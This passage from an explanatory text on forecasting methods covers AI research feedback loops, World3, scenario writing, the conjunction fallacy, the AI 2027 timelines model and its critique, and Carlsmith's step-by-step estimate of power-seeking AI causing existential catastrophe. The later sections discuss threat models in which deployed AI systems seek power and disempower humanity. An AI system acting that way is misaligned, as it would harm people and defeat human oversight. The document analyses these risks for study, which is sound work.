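The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that number roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent is enough. The threshold rises instead if research effort has grown faster than they assumed. Such faster growth is quite possible, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

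The 9 per cent is also an average, and the authors expect the recent figure to be higher. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19 per cent. Two of the authors, who work at METR, call the calibration "very loose" in the METR note and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

The loop may also weaken because AI may speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, and making that process even cheaper would save almost nothing more. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until it reaches a part that AI can't improve. Shortages of data or of computing power for experiments could have the same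 effect. On the other hand, the calibration leaves out a financial loop, in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computers.

New evidence came in November 2026, after METR's staff had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Their central estimate was that the company's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could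 help other developers go faster.

Speed can double even when the loop's strength is below 1. In a simple version of the model, with training compute held fixed, a loop of strength 0.5 eventually doubles the growth rate that outside inputs alone would produce, by the same formula 1/(1 − *r*), and the growth rate then stays there. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that if the acceleration compounds instead, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A single doubling doesn't show whether the acceleration will compound.

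Sceptics doubt that the loop is close to running away. Smith (2026) summarises the dispute in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* The writer Ramez Naam argued in September that AI could still automate only short pieces of research and that each gain in capability brings a smaller speed-up. He also saw no sign of acceleration, though METR's later findings weaken that argument. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas point out that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last. On the other side, Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI systems went from hopeless to outstanding in about three years.

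Others dispute the form of the model. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than models borrowed from economics suggest, and that researchers have neglected how long each feedback loop takes. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out how that time limits the speed of growth. In his model, a small improvement multiplies by at most *R* in each development cycle, where *R* is the gain divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If *R* is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement takes at least about ten months to double, however many computers the developer buys.

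Burtsev also shows that modelling one company alone can miss the danger. Suppose two laboratories each have a gain of 0.6 from their own work, and each picks up another 0.5 from the other's published results and software. Neither would run away alone, but together they have a gain of 1.1 and would. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate their model with a productivity figure from Anthropic's engineers, and a boundary around Anthropic would leave out what other companies learn from its work.

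On this evidence, "not yet" is a reasonable but weak best guess about the period Cunningham and colleagues studied. The loop is probably getting stronger, and the public numbers are too rough to distinguish 0.6 from 1.

### The Limits to Growth

The best-known feedback model, World3, is more than fifty years old, so people have had time to compare it with events. In 1972 Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at MIT published *The Limits to Growth*, a study for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people. The study used World3, which developed from an earlier world model by Forrester, to simulate the world from 1900 to 2100.

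World3 tracks population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. Two reinforcing loops drive growth: more people have more children, and more factories produce the means to build more factories. Balancing loops slow this growth as resources run down, pollution builds up and food becomes scarce, but only after long delays. In most runs, population and industry therefore grow past what the planet can support and then collapse. In the standard run, which assumes no major change in how people behave, this happens before 2100 because resources become too expensive to extract. When the modellers doubled the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead.

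*The Limits to Growth* uses chromium to argue that better data would change little. In 1972 the known reserves would have lasted 420 years at a constant rate of use, but only 95 years with use growing by 2.6 per cent a year. If the true reserves were five times as large, they would last 154 years at the same growth rate. Even an error that large would delay exhaustion by only about 60 years.

Researchers at the University of Sussex replied in 1973 with *Models of Doom*, edited by Sam Cole, Christopher Freeman and others. They argued that much of the data was poor and that the results depended on a few pessimistic assumptions. Their most damaging objection was to the structure of World3, which had exponential growth in people and factories but not in technology. When they let resource supply and pollution control improve by a small percentage every year, they could put off the collapse indefinitely.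 If a higher price for chromium leads people to recycle it or find substitutes, for example, a new balancing loop slows its use, and the metal may never run out. The critics also objected that the model left out people's ability to see trouble coming and change course.

Their own assumption was also strong, since it requires technology to keep improving forever, fast enough and at an affordable cost. But they had shown that the collapse followed from the choice of loops, and that measuring the same loops more accurately could not settle the argument.

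World3 has fitted later data better than its reputation suggests. In 2008 Graham Turner compared the book's scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted best. Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison in 2021 with newer data. The closest fits were the run with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and a run with rapid technological progress, which ends in a much milder decline. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3's parameters to fit recent data, and the model still produced a collapse, but with somewhat later peaks.

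These matches are weaker evidence than they look. Most of the data comes from the decades of growth, when the scenarios hardly differ, and any model that extended the trends of 1970 would have done fairly well. The two scenarios that fit best in Herrington's study lead to very different futures. The data therefore supports the growth that World3 described but does not yet test the collapse that made the model famous. The preferred scenario and the dates of the peaks have also changed as new data came in.

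An analyst therefore has more reason to trust the shape of the trend a feedback model predicts than its dates, provided that the model contains the loops that matter. The hospital's managers can expect the recorded error rate to fall while more errors escape, because that follows from adding orders without adding minutes. The analyst should not predict the month in which injury reports will make them stop, because that depends on a delay the analyst guessed. The predicted shape is less reliable for the loop in AI research, which may be near the point where *r* equals 1, because a small error in one number there can change the shape as well as the date.

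## Writing a scenario and checking the model behind it

The feedback model predicts that more errors will reach patients as the hospital's managers add orders, but it doesn't describe any particular patient. A scenario does. The analyst might turn the familiar case of the outdated weight into this one:

*In March the vendor changes how the assistant treats a missing weight. In April a woman returns after a long illness, and a dose based on last year's weight gets past both the doctor and the pharmacist. On Sunday she collapses at home, and the emergency doctor can't find out what she has taken.*

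To write the scenario, she took a loss scenario from her STPA, put the events in order, and asked at each step who was acting, what that person knew and why the next event would follow. She also marked the points where a different decision would have changed the outcome, such as when the doctor didn't have the woman weighed. The scenario's quality depends on whether she means it to prepare the managers or to tell them what will happen.

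### Exploring and forecasting

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, made scenarios popular in the 1950s and 1960s by using them to think through how a nuclear war might begin and what might follow. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell wrote scenarios for managers who were used to cheap and steady supplies. In one, the producing countries held back oil and the price jumped, as happened in late 1973. In a war game, players on opposing sides choose the moves, so the story can include decisions the organisers would not have thought of.

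Scenarios like these can be useful without coming true. If the hospital's managers read about the Sunday collapse and ask who would ring the vendor, they may discover that nobody has a number to ring at weekends. They should fix that even if the woman, the drug and the month are all wrong. An analyst who is exploring possibilities usually writes several very different scenarios, so that readers don't assume one will happen.

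A forecasting scenario describes what its writers think will happen, and readers can later check it against events. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) state that their goal is "predictive accuracy". Their story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it builds superhuman AI in 2027. The story then branches into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again.

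The team also defends the story as exploration. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which the forecasters published in late 2025, compares it to the war games in which the US military plays out an invasion of Taiwan. Nobody expects such a game to predict the war precisely, but it leaves the players better prepared and less surprised. That is a fair defence of the story, but not of its dates. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades. That person needs to know how likely the early dates are.

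Even the year in the title is easy to misread. In April 2025 the writers thought 2027 was the single most likely year for this kind of AI to arrive, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, were later. Daniel Kokotajlo's was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. The median can be later than the most likely year because this kind of AI could not arrive much sooner than 2027 but could arrive decades later. In November 2025 the writers added a note to the website to explain this.

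### How detail makes a story convincing

The analyst could make her scenario more gripping by adding that an engineer had warned the vendor about old weights and his manager had ignored him. That detail would also make the scenario less likely, because it would exclude every case in which the rest happens without a warning. Under the *conjunction rule*, the probability that A and B both happen can't be higher than the probability that B happens.

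People often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a woman called Linda, who was 31, single and outspoken, had studied philosophy and had cared deeply about social justice as a student. The researchers asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second answer, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

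The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman changed the first statement to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". In a new group, 57 per cent still rated the detailed statement as more likely. Knowledge of the subject didn't help much either. When Tversky and Kahneman gave practising doctors lists of symptoms a patient might have, the doctors ranked an unlikely symptom together with a likely one as more likely than the unlikely symptom alone in 91 per cent of cases.

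The experiments on forecasts are closest to scenario writing. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group, mostly professional analysts, for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The average answer was 0.14 per cent. A second group gave 0.47 per cent for a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. Students put the probability of a flood drowning more than a thousand people somewhere in North America at 2.2 per cent, and that of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1 per cent. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay that applies these results to futurists, points out that each person saw only one version, so nobody could have taken the short version to mean a suspension without an invasion.

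Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when a scenario includes a plausible cause, people think about how likely the outcome would be *if* the cause occurred, and that this higher probability raises their estimate that both will happen. Suppose 100 hospitals use the assistant. The vendor changes the rule for missing weights in 20 of them, and 10 of those 20 then give somebody a wrong dose. Another 8 hospitals give a wrong dose for other reasons. A wrong dose therefore occurs in 18 hospitals, and the analyst's scenario occurs in 10. But a manager who has just read the scenario may be thinking of the 10 out of 20, and so estimate its probability as closer to 50% than to 10%.

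Counting cases like this also reduces the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure was higher in 65 per cent of the students' answers. Only 25 per cent made this mistake when asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, and 11 per cent when they also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke mistakes, so these rates don't show how often planners make such mistakes at work.

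They accept that a scenario can show that something is feasible. Someone who had thought superhuman AI impossible before 2040 might therefore have good reason to reconsider after reading a coherent account of how it could happen in 2027. But they warn that using scenarios as the main way to judge probabilities can be highly misleading. *AI 2027* is as concrete and quantitative as its writers could make it, and they acknowledged that this meant describing one of many possible futures. A reader who wants to judge how probable that future is has to look at the forecasting model published with the scenario.

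### The model behind AI 2027

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted when an AI company would first have a *superhuman coder*, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. In the story, the first superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year.

The simpler of the two methods extends a trend in *time horizons*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then works out the length of task an AI model can complete at a given success rate. In early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80 per cent time horizon of 15 minutes, so it succeeded four times out of five on tasks that take skilled people about 15 minutes.

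Lifland and Jurkovic then settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months for the horizon. METR had found a doubling time of about seven months over 2019 to 2025 and about three and a half months since 2024. Lifland put the horizon a superhuman coder would need at ten years of work, or 20,000 hours, partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones. Jurkovic put it at a month and a half, or about 250 hours. Both gave wide ranges, and Lifland's ran from one month to 1,200 years.

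The last choice was the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45 per cent probability to every doubling taking the same time, 45 per cent to each taking 10 per cent less time than the one before, and 10 per cent to each taking 10 per cent more. The model also adds a few months for making the AI fast and cheap, subtracts about a month because companies have better AI systems in-house than they release, and speeds up the whole process as AI begins to help with AI research. It runs many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. With either forecaster's inputs, the median date was in 2027.

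### Infinity in 45 months

If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.65, and so on. The total time for *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 45 months but never passes it. An unlimited number of doublings therefore fits into 45 months, and on a curve starting from March 2025 the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028.

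The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula. It affects only the number of doublings needed to reach 20,000 hours, which is about 16.3 from 15 minutes and about 52 from 15 nanoseconds. This makes little difference because the late doublings take almost no time.

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
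| 15 minutes | 250 hours | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 20,000 hours | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 20,000 hours | 234 months | 45 months |

These times leave out the speed-up from AI research and the other adjustments. An AI that starts 60 billion times worse needs another 13 years to catch up if the doubling time is constant, but only another eight months if the doubling time keeps shrinking.

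The curve also makes Lifland and Jurkovic's disagreement about the threshold look unimportant. Their thresholds differ by a factor of 80, which makes a difference of 28 months if every doubling takes the same time, but 8 months if each is 10 per cent shorter than the last. The rate of shrinkage matters more. Going from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours would take 51 months if each doubling were 5 per cent shorter than the last, and 28 months if each were 15 per cent shorter. Yet the first version of the model fixed the shrinkage at 10 per cent in every run that used the shrinking curve.

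### The critique and the reply

In June 2025 a physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. He objected that a sensible model should not predict the same date for an AI that starts at 15 nanoseconds, and that the evidence for this curve was thin. He also showed that many different curves fit METR's data and lead to very different futures, and he argued that nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little support.

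He also found an error in the code by running the model backwards. For the years before 2025, it multiplied the speed of research by less than 1, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down. The multiplier was supposed to rise gradually from about 1.1 in 2025 to 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, the published code gave the geometric mean of those two numbers, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the part above 1, which goes from 0.1 to 7.5, and then add the 1 back, which would have given 1.87. The model had therefore been speeding up AI research much too early.

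The forecasters paid titotal $500 and agreed that this error alone had made their median nine months too early. That correction, together with others from a second critic, Peter Johnson, and a few from the forecasters themselves, moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. The forecasters described revisions of this size as normal in a young field. That may be true, but few people who read the story in April could have known that corrections would move the model's median by more than two years.

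They didn't accept the objection about nanoseconds, because they think how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable the AI already is. An analyst who lowers the starting horizon should therefore lengthen the first doubling time too. On the same curve, an AI with a one-minute horizon would have a doubling time of 6.8 months, compared with 4.5 months for an AI with a 15-minute horizon, and its horizon would become infinite 23 months later. This is a good answer to the example, but the date when the horizon becomes infinite still depends on only two numbers, the current doubling time and the rate at which it shrinks, and nobody has measured the second one well.

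In their reply, the forecasters give two arguments for the shrinking curve itself. First, if an AI can eventually do every coding task that a person can do, however long it takes the person, at least 80 per cent of the time, its 80 per cent horizon is infinite by definition. A horizon with a constant doubling time never becomes infinite, so the doublings must speed up at some point. Second, going from a one-minute task to a two-minute task may take new specialised knowledge, while going from a thousand-year task to a two-thousand-year task mostly takes more of the same planning and correcting of mistakes. For these reasons, the forecasters think they should have given faster-than-exponential growth a higher probability than the 45 per cent they gave it.

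The argument from infinity shows that the curve must bend if such an AI ever arrives, but not that it bends between 15 minutes and ten years, or by 10 per cent at each doubling. Lifland tried to estimate the bend from his own experience of programming, without first checking what his answers implied for the model. When he compared the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks, each doubling came out about 7 per cent easier than the last. When he compared the step from one to four weeks with the step from one to four years, each doubling came out 30 per cent easier. These estimates suggest that the model's curve bends too early and then not enough, though he doesn't regard them as strong evidence.

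In answer to the complaint about life decisions, the forecasters argue that people have to decide on some basis, and that "vibes+modeling" is better than vibes alone. The episode gives some support to both sides. Titotal could find the error because the forecasters had published their code, and nobody can debug a hunch. On the other hand, Lifland's overall judgement in April 2025, which took into account factors outside the model, had a median of 2030. That was much closer to the corrected model's November 2029 than the published model was. (Neither date has arrived, so this shows only that his adjustment happened to point the same way as the corrections.)

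Intuition also went into parts of the work that looked like curve fitting. The forecasters' second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. A fitted curve predicted that AI would roughly match the best human on these tasks in 2026, but the simulation used each forecaster's own range for that date instead, and Lifland's extended to January 2031. The write-up included the ranges, but titotal complained that readers would think the forecast came from the fitted curve. The forecasters have since made it clearer that the simulation used their own ranges, and in December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

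### The forecasts since then

The same team replaced the model in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old models had, largely because the team now expected AI to help less before that point.

Two months later the team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule and that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75 per cent after a preliminary look at newer data. The result depends on how they combine the predictions. They averaged within categories first to get the original 65 per cent. Counting every prediction equally would have given 75 per cent, and the median prediction 84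 per cent, but they consider those versions less informative. At 65 per cent of the pace, the scenario's final stage, from automated coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

Their forecasts moved earlier again during 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", which they define as an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The change came partly from measurement, since the latest AI models had longer horizons and METR's revised set of tasks showed a faster trend. Kokotajlo also made a judgement that the necessary horizon was one year rather than three, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

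In November, after METR's report on the pace of research inside Anthropic, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Kokotajlo as expecting the intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all". In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi thinks the latest changes go in the right direction but too far, and puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half. He also suspects many people are catching up with evidence they should have considered months earlier.

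Kokotajlo's forecast is back to roughly the year in the title. He reached it with a different model, different inputs and evidence that didn't exist when the 2025 model was built, so the match doesn't show that the 2025 model was right.

### What a good early fit can show

METR's 80 per cent horizon had reached 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026, fourteen months after the model's starting point. Without any speed-up from AI research, the model's curve with a shrinking doubling time gives 2 hours 54 minutes for that month. A constant doubling time of four months gives 2 hours 50 minutes, so the close match is little evidence that the doubling time is shrinking.

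| Months after March 2025 | Each doubling 10% shorter, starting at 4.5 months | Every doubling takes four months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (May 2026) | 2 h 54 min | 2 h 50 min |
| 24 (March 2027) | 38 hours | 16 hours |
| 30 (September 2027) | 344 hours | 45 hours |
| 37 (April 2028) | about 21,500 hours | about 150 hours |

The two curves differ by only four minutes in May 2026, so no measurement of this kind could have distinguished them by then. By April 2028 they differ by a factor of more than 140. METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, so some of the measured growth from 15 minutes to three hours may come from the new tasks. The growth is still evidence against the expectation that progress would slow to METR's older doubling time of seven months, which would have produced a horizon of only about an hour.

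The forecasters concede much of this. In 2025 Kokotajlo posted that a new result seemed consistent with the scenario's "controversial superexponential prediction", while warning that it was far too early to call. The curve he showed was a separate illustration, not output from the model. Each doubling in it was supposed to be 15 per cent easier, but the code contained an error. In their reply to titotal, the forecasters point out that the model's central path was lower in 2025, so the new results would have looked even better against it. They also grant that such results are mostly evidence about how fast the horizon is doubling, and much less about whether the doublings are getting shorter.

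By the spring of 2027 the curves should be distinguishable, if METR has tasks long enough to test them. Even then, a bend in the data would have two possible causes. Long tasks may be getting easier to master, which is the assumption behind the shrinking curve, or AI may be speeding up the research while each doubling takes as much work as before. Lifland and Jurkovic's model includes both mechanisms. METR's finding that AI already accounts for most of the acceleration inside Anthropic makes the second a serious possibility. To tell them apart, an analyst would need to measure how much research each doubling takes, as well as how many months.

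The shape may also depend on which tasks people measure. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that the doublings are already getting easier on software tasks whose results are easy to check, because an AI that keeps noticing its mistakes can keep going. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that on OpenAI's own research work, the length of task that AI could complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's chart would suggest. Both could be right, since work inside a company includes vague instructions and results that nobody can check automatically. If so, METR's horizon could follow the predicted curve closely while the superhuman coder was still years away.

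The forecasters have come to see the step from a horizon to a working replacement for engineers as a serious weakness. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it is unclear what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the engineers at AI companies, which is closer to what they want to predict but harder for outsiders to check.

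The hospital's analyst could be misled in the same way. Suppose a woman receives a wrong dose in April, as the scenario predicted. The managers are impressed and have the assistant's screen redesigned to show the date of every weight. But if the dose was wrong because somebody typed 86 kilograms instead of 68 that morning, the date on the screen would have been correct, and the new design would not have helped her.

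## Multiplying the probabilities of steps

The hospital's analyst has a scenario in which a dose based on an old weight gets past both the doctor and the pharmacist, and the managers want to know how often wrong doses get through. She can estimate this by splitting the scenario into steps, giving each step a probability and multiplying the probabilities.

### The chain rule

Suppose 40 of every 1,000 drafts contain a wrong dose. The doctor misses 20 of the 40, and the pharmacist misses four of those 20. (These numbers are inventions too.) Four drafts in 1,000 therefore lead to a wrong dose, and the analyst gets the same answer by multiplying three fractions:

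40/1,000 × 20/40 × 4/20 = 4/1,000.

The last two fractions are conditional probabilities, because each covers only the errors left over from the step before. For any three events, the *chain rule* is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The rule is exact even when the events strongly affect one another, so mistakes come from the numbers an analyst puts into it. Suppose the hospital tests the pharmacist by planting errors among her orders, and she misses only 5 per cent of them. An analyst who used that figure for the last step would predict one wrong dose in 1,000 instead of four. The figure is too low because some planted errors are easy to spot, whereas a doctor has already missed any error that reaches her in real work.

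The result also covers only one route to harm. If a nurse takes the wrong drug from the ward's own stock, the patient can be harmed without any of the three steps occurring.

### Six steps to an AI catastrophe

The best-known use of the chain rule in this field is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how likely people were to lose control of advanced AI permanently by 2070. He considered systems that can beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. He split the path to this outcome into steps and gave each one a probability, assuming that all the earlier steps had happened.

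| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
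| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith put the probability of a trillion-dollar disaster at 65 per cent. That may seem high, but it assumes that people already have strong reasons to deploy dangerous systems that look safe. He gave the next step, the end of human control, only 40 per cent because a trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of losing control. He thought governments and companies might well stop the problem at that point.

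He rounded the product to 5 per cent and asked readers to treat it as very tentative. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 0.1 to about 40 per cent. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent but did not change the 2021 figures for the steps. A reader who is now certain that people will be able to build such systems by 2070 can replace the first figure, 65 per cent, with 100, which raises the product to 8 per cent. Faster progress in AI would therefore not take the estimate past 10 per cent unless it also made some later step more likely. Slightly raising each of the first five figures, to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent, would double the product and take it past 10 per cent, although few people could say whether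 they believed 40 per cent or 46.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who both think disaster from advanced AI is likely, argue that calculations like this tend to give probabilities that are too low. Yudkowsky calls the error the *multiple-stage fallacy*, which combines three mistakes.

One mistake is to estimate the probability of a later step without fully assuming that the earlier steps happened. Suppose someone doubts that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones, because she trusts engineers to solve such problems. To judge the next step, she has to assume that the problem turned out to be hard anyway and that her trust in engineers was misplaced. If she still relies on that trust, her estimate will be too low.

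Another mistake is to treat a step as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. The chain rule gives the probability that *all* the steps happen, which is lower than the probability of the outcome if there are other ways to reach it.

People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. If ten steps each have a probability of 99 per cent, all ten will happen about 90 per cent of the time. Someone who never goes above 90 per cent for any step will get at most about 35 per cent. Someone who wants a claim to look unlikely can exploit this by splitting it into more steps.

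Carlsmith raises the same worries about his own argument. He agrees that his product is a lower bound, because someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident or build one out of scientific curiosity. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In a later discussion he said he doubted that they made up more than about half of the risk, a much looser limit. If they made up half, the total would be about 10 per cent.

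Carlsmith replies to the critics that refusing to decompose an argument can hide how many things have to be true. If somebody says that AI has a 20 per cent chance of taking over, a listener can't tell whether the speaker has allowed for the possibility that nobody will want to build such systems. He also points out that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. In experiments on the conjunction fallacy, people who judged a detailed story as a whole rated it as too likely, which supports his point. So there is evidence of error in both directions, and none of it shows which error is larger for a forecast about AI.

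As a check, Carlsmith compressed his six premises into three, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent. Their product is also about 5 per cent. But he had tried to keep the two versions consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the six premises, so the agreement adds little support for the estimate.

Soares proposed a more demanding check in his review of the report. He argued that *survival* requires many things to go right. If there are five such things, each with a probability of 80 per cent given the ones before, humanity has a 33 per cent chance of surviving, and the risk of catastrophe is 67 per cent. A perfectly consistent person would get the same risk from Carlsmith's list of steps towards catastrophe as from Soares's list of steps towards safety. Someone who avoids extreme numbers will get a low risk from the first list and a high one from the second. An analyst can write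 both lists, and if the answers disagree, some of her numbers don't express what she believes.

### Twelve people fill in the numbers

Carlsmith asked other people to review the report, and twelve of them gave overall estimates, which ranged from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent. The table shows five of these estimates beside Carlsmith's own. Two of the reviewers, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, later worked on *AI 2027*.

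| | Possible | Incentives | Safe systems much harder | Trillion-dollar damage | Humanity loses power | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
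| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Splitting an estimate into steps makes it easier to see where two people disagree. Thorstad's overall probability is more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and two steps account for most of the difference. Thorstad's probability that safe systems will be much harder to build is 400 times lower, and his probability that humanity loses power is 80 times lower. They roughly agree about whether people will be able to build the systems, and almost exactly that permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe.

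Thorstad has since developed his side of that argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He accepts that power would help an AI system achieve many different goals, but denies that the system would therefore pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To cause a catastrophe, an AI system would have to care so little about such things that it would accept humanity's ruin in order to gain power. He thinks the existing arguments that AI systems would be like this are weak.

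Some of his evidence comes from asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This shows the model can recognise a monstrous plan, which counts against older stories of machines that take instructions too literally, but it is poor evidence of how a more powerful system would act when it wasn't being questioned. Still, the dispute is now about a definite question that researchers can investigate.

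The table also shows two ways of handling a product that looks wrong. Garfinkel multiplied his answers and accepted the result, 0.4 per cent, though he wrote in a comment on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that it surprised him and that he would have predicted "closer to a couple percent". He and Carlsmith both thought the number of steps might have lowered his answer. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44 per cent, but he gave 65 per cent overall, partly to allow for the multiple-stage fallacy. In both cases the steps disagree with the overall judgement. To find out which to correct, each man would have to go back through his steps and ask what he had failed to imagine.

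Some readers reached estimates close to Carlsmith's. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, assigned his own probabilities to the steps before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 per cent. He later moved to about 4 per cent because he thought he had rated the fourth step too low. He attributed the remaining gap from Carlsmith's 5 per cent mainly to his greater optimism about remedies, and called such differences tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

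### When one cause affects several steps

Reviewers who gave a high probability to one step tended to give high probabilities to the others. Their answers are positively correlated in 13 of the 15 possible pairs of the six steps. (This calculation leaves out one anonymous reviewer and divides Soares's combined answers evenly between the steps they cover.) All 15 correlations come from the same few people, so they are weak evidence. But we would expect this pattern if people bring a general outlook to every step. For example, someone who expects sudden jumps in AI ability may think that safe systems are harder to build and that a takeover is harder to stop.

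An analyst who doesn't know which outlook is right has to be careful with averages. Suppose a catastrophe needs five steps. In a fragile world each step has a probability of 0.9, and in a robust world each has a probability of 0.3. The analyst thinks the two worlds equally likely, so her average for each step is 0.6. Multiplying the averages gives

0.6⁵ = 0.078, or about 8 per cent.

But there is no world in which each step has a probability of 0.6. The correct calculation works out the whole chain in each world first, and then takes the average:

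½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.3⁵ = ½ × 0.590 + ½ × 0.002 = 0.296, or about 30 per cent.

The chain rule also gives 30 per cent if the analyst updates after each step. Each step that happens is evidence that she is in the fragile world, so the next step becomes more likely.

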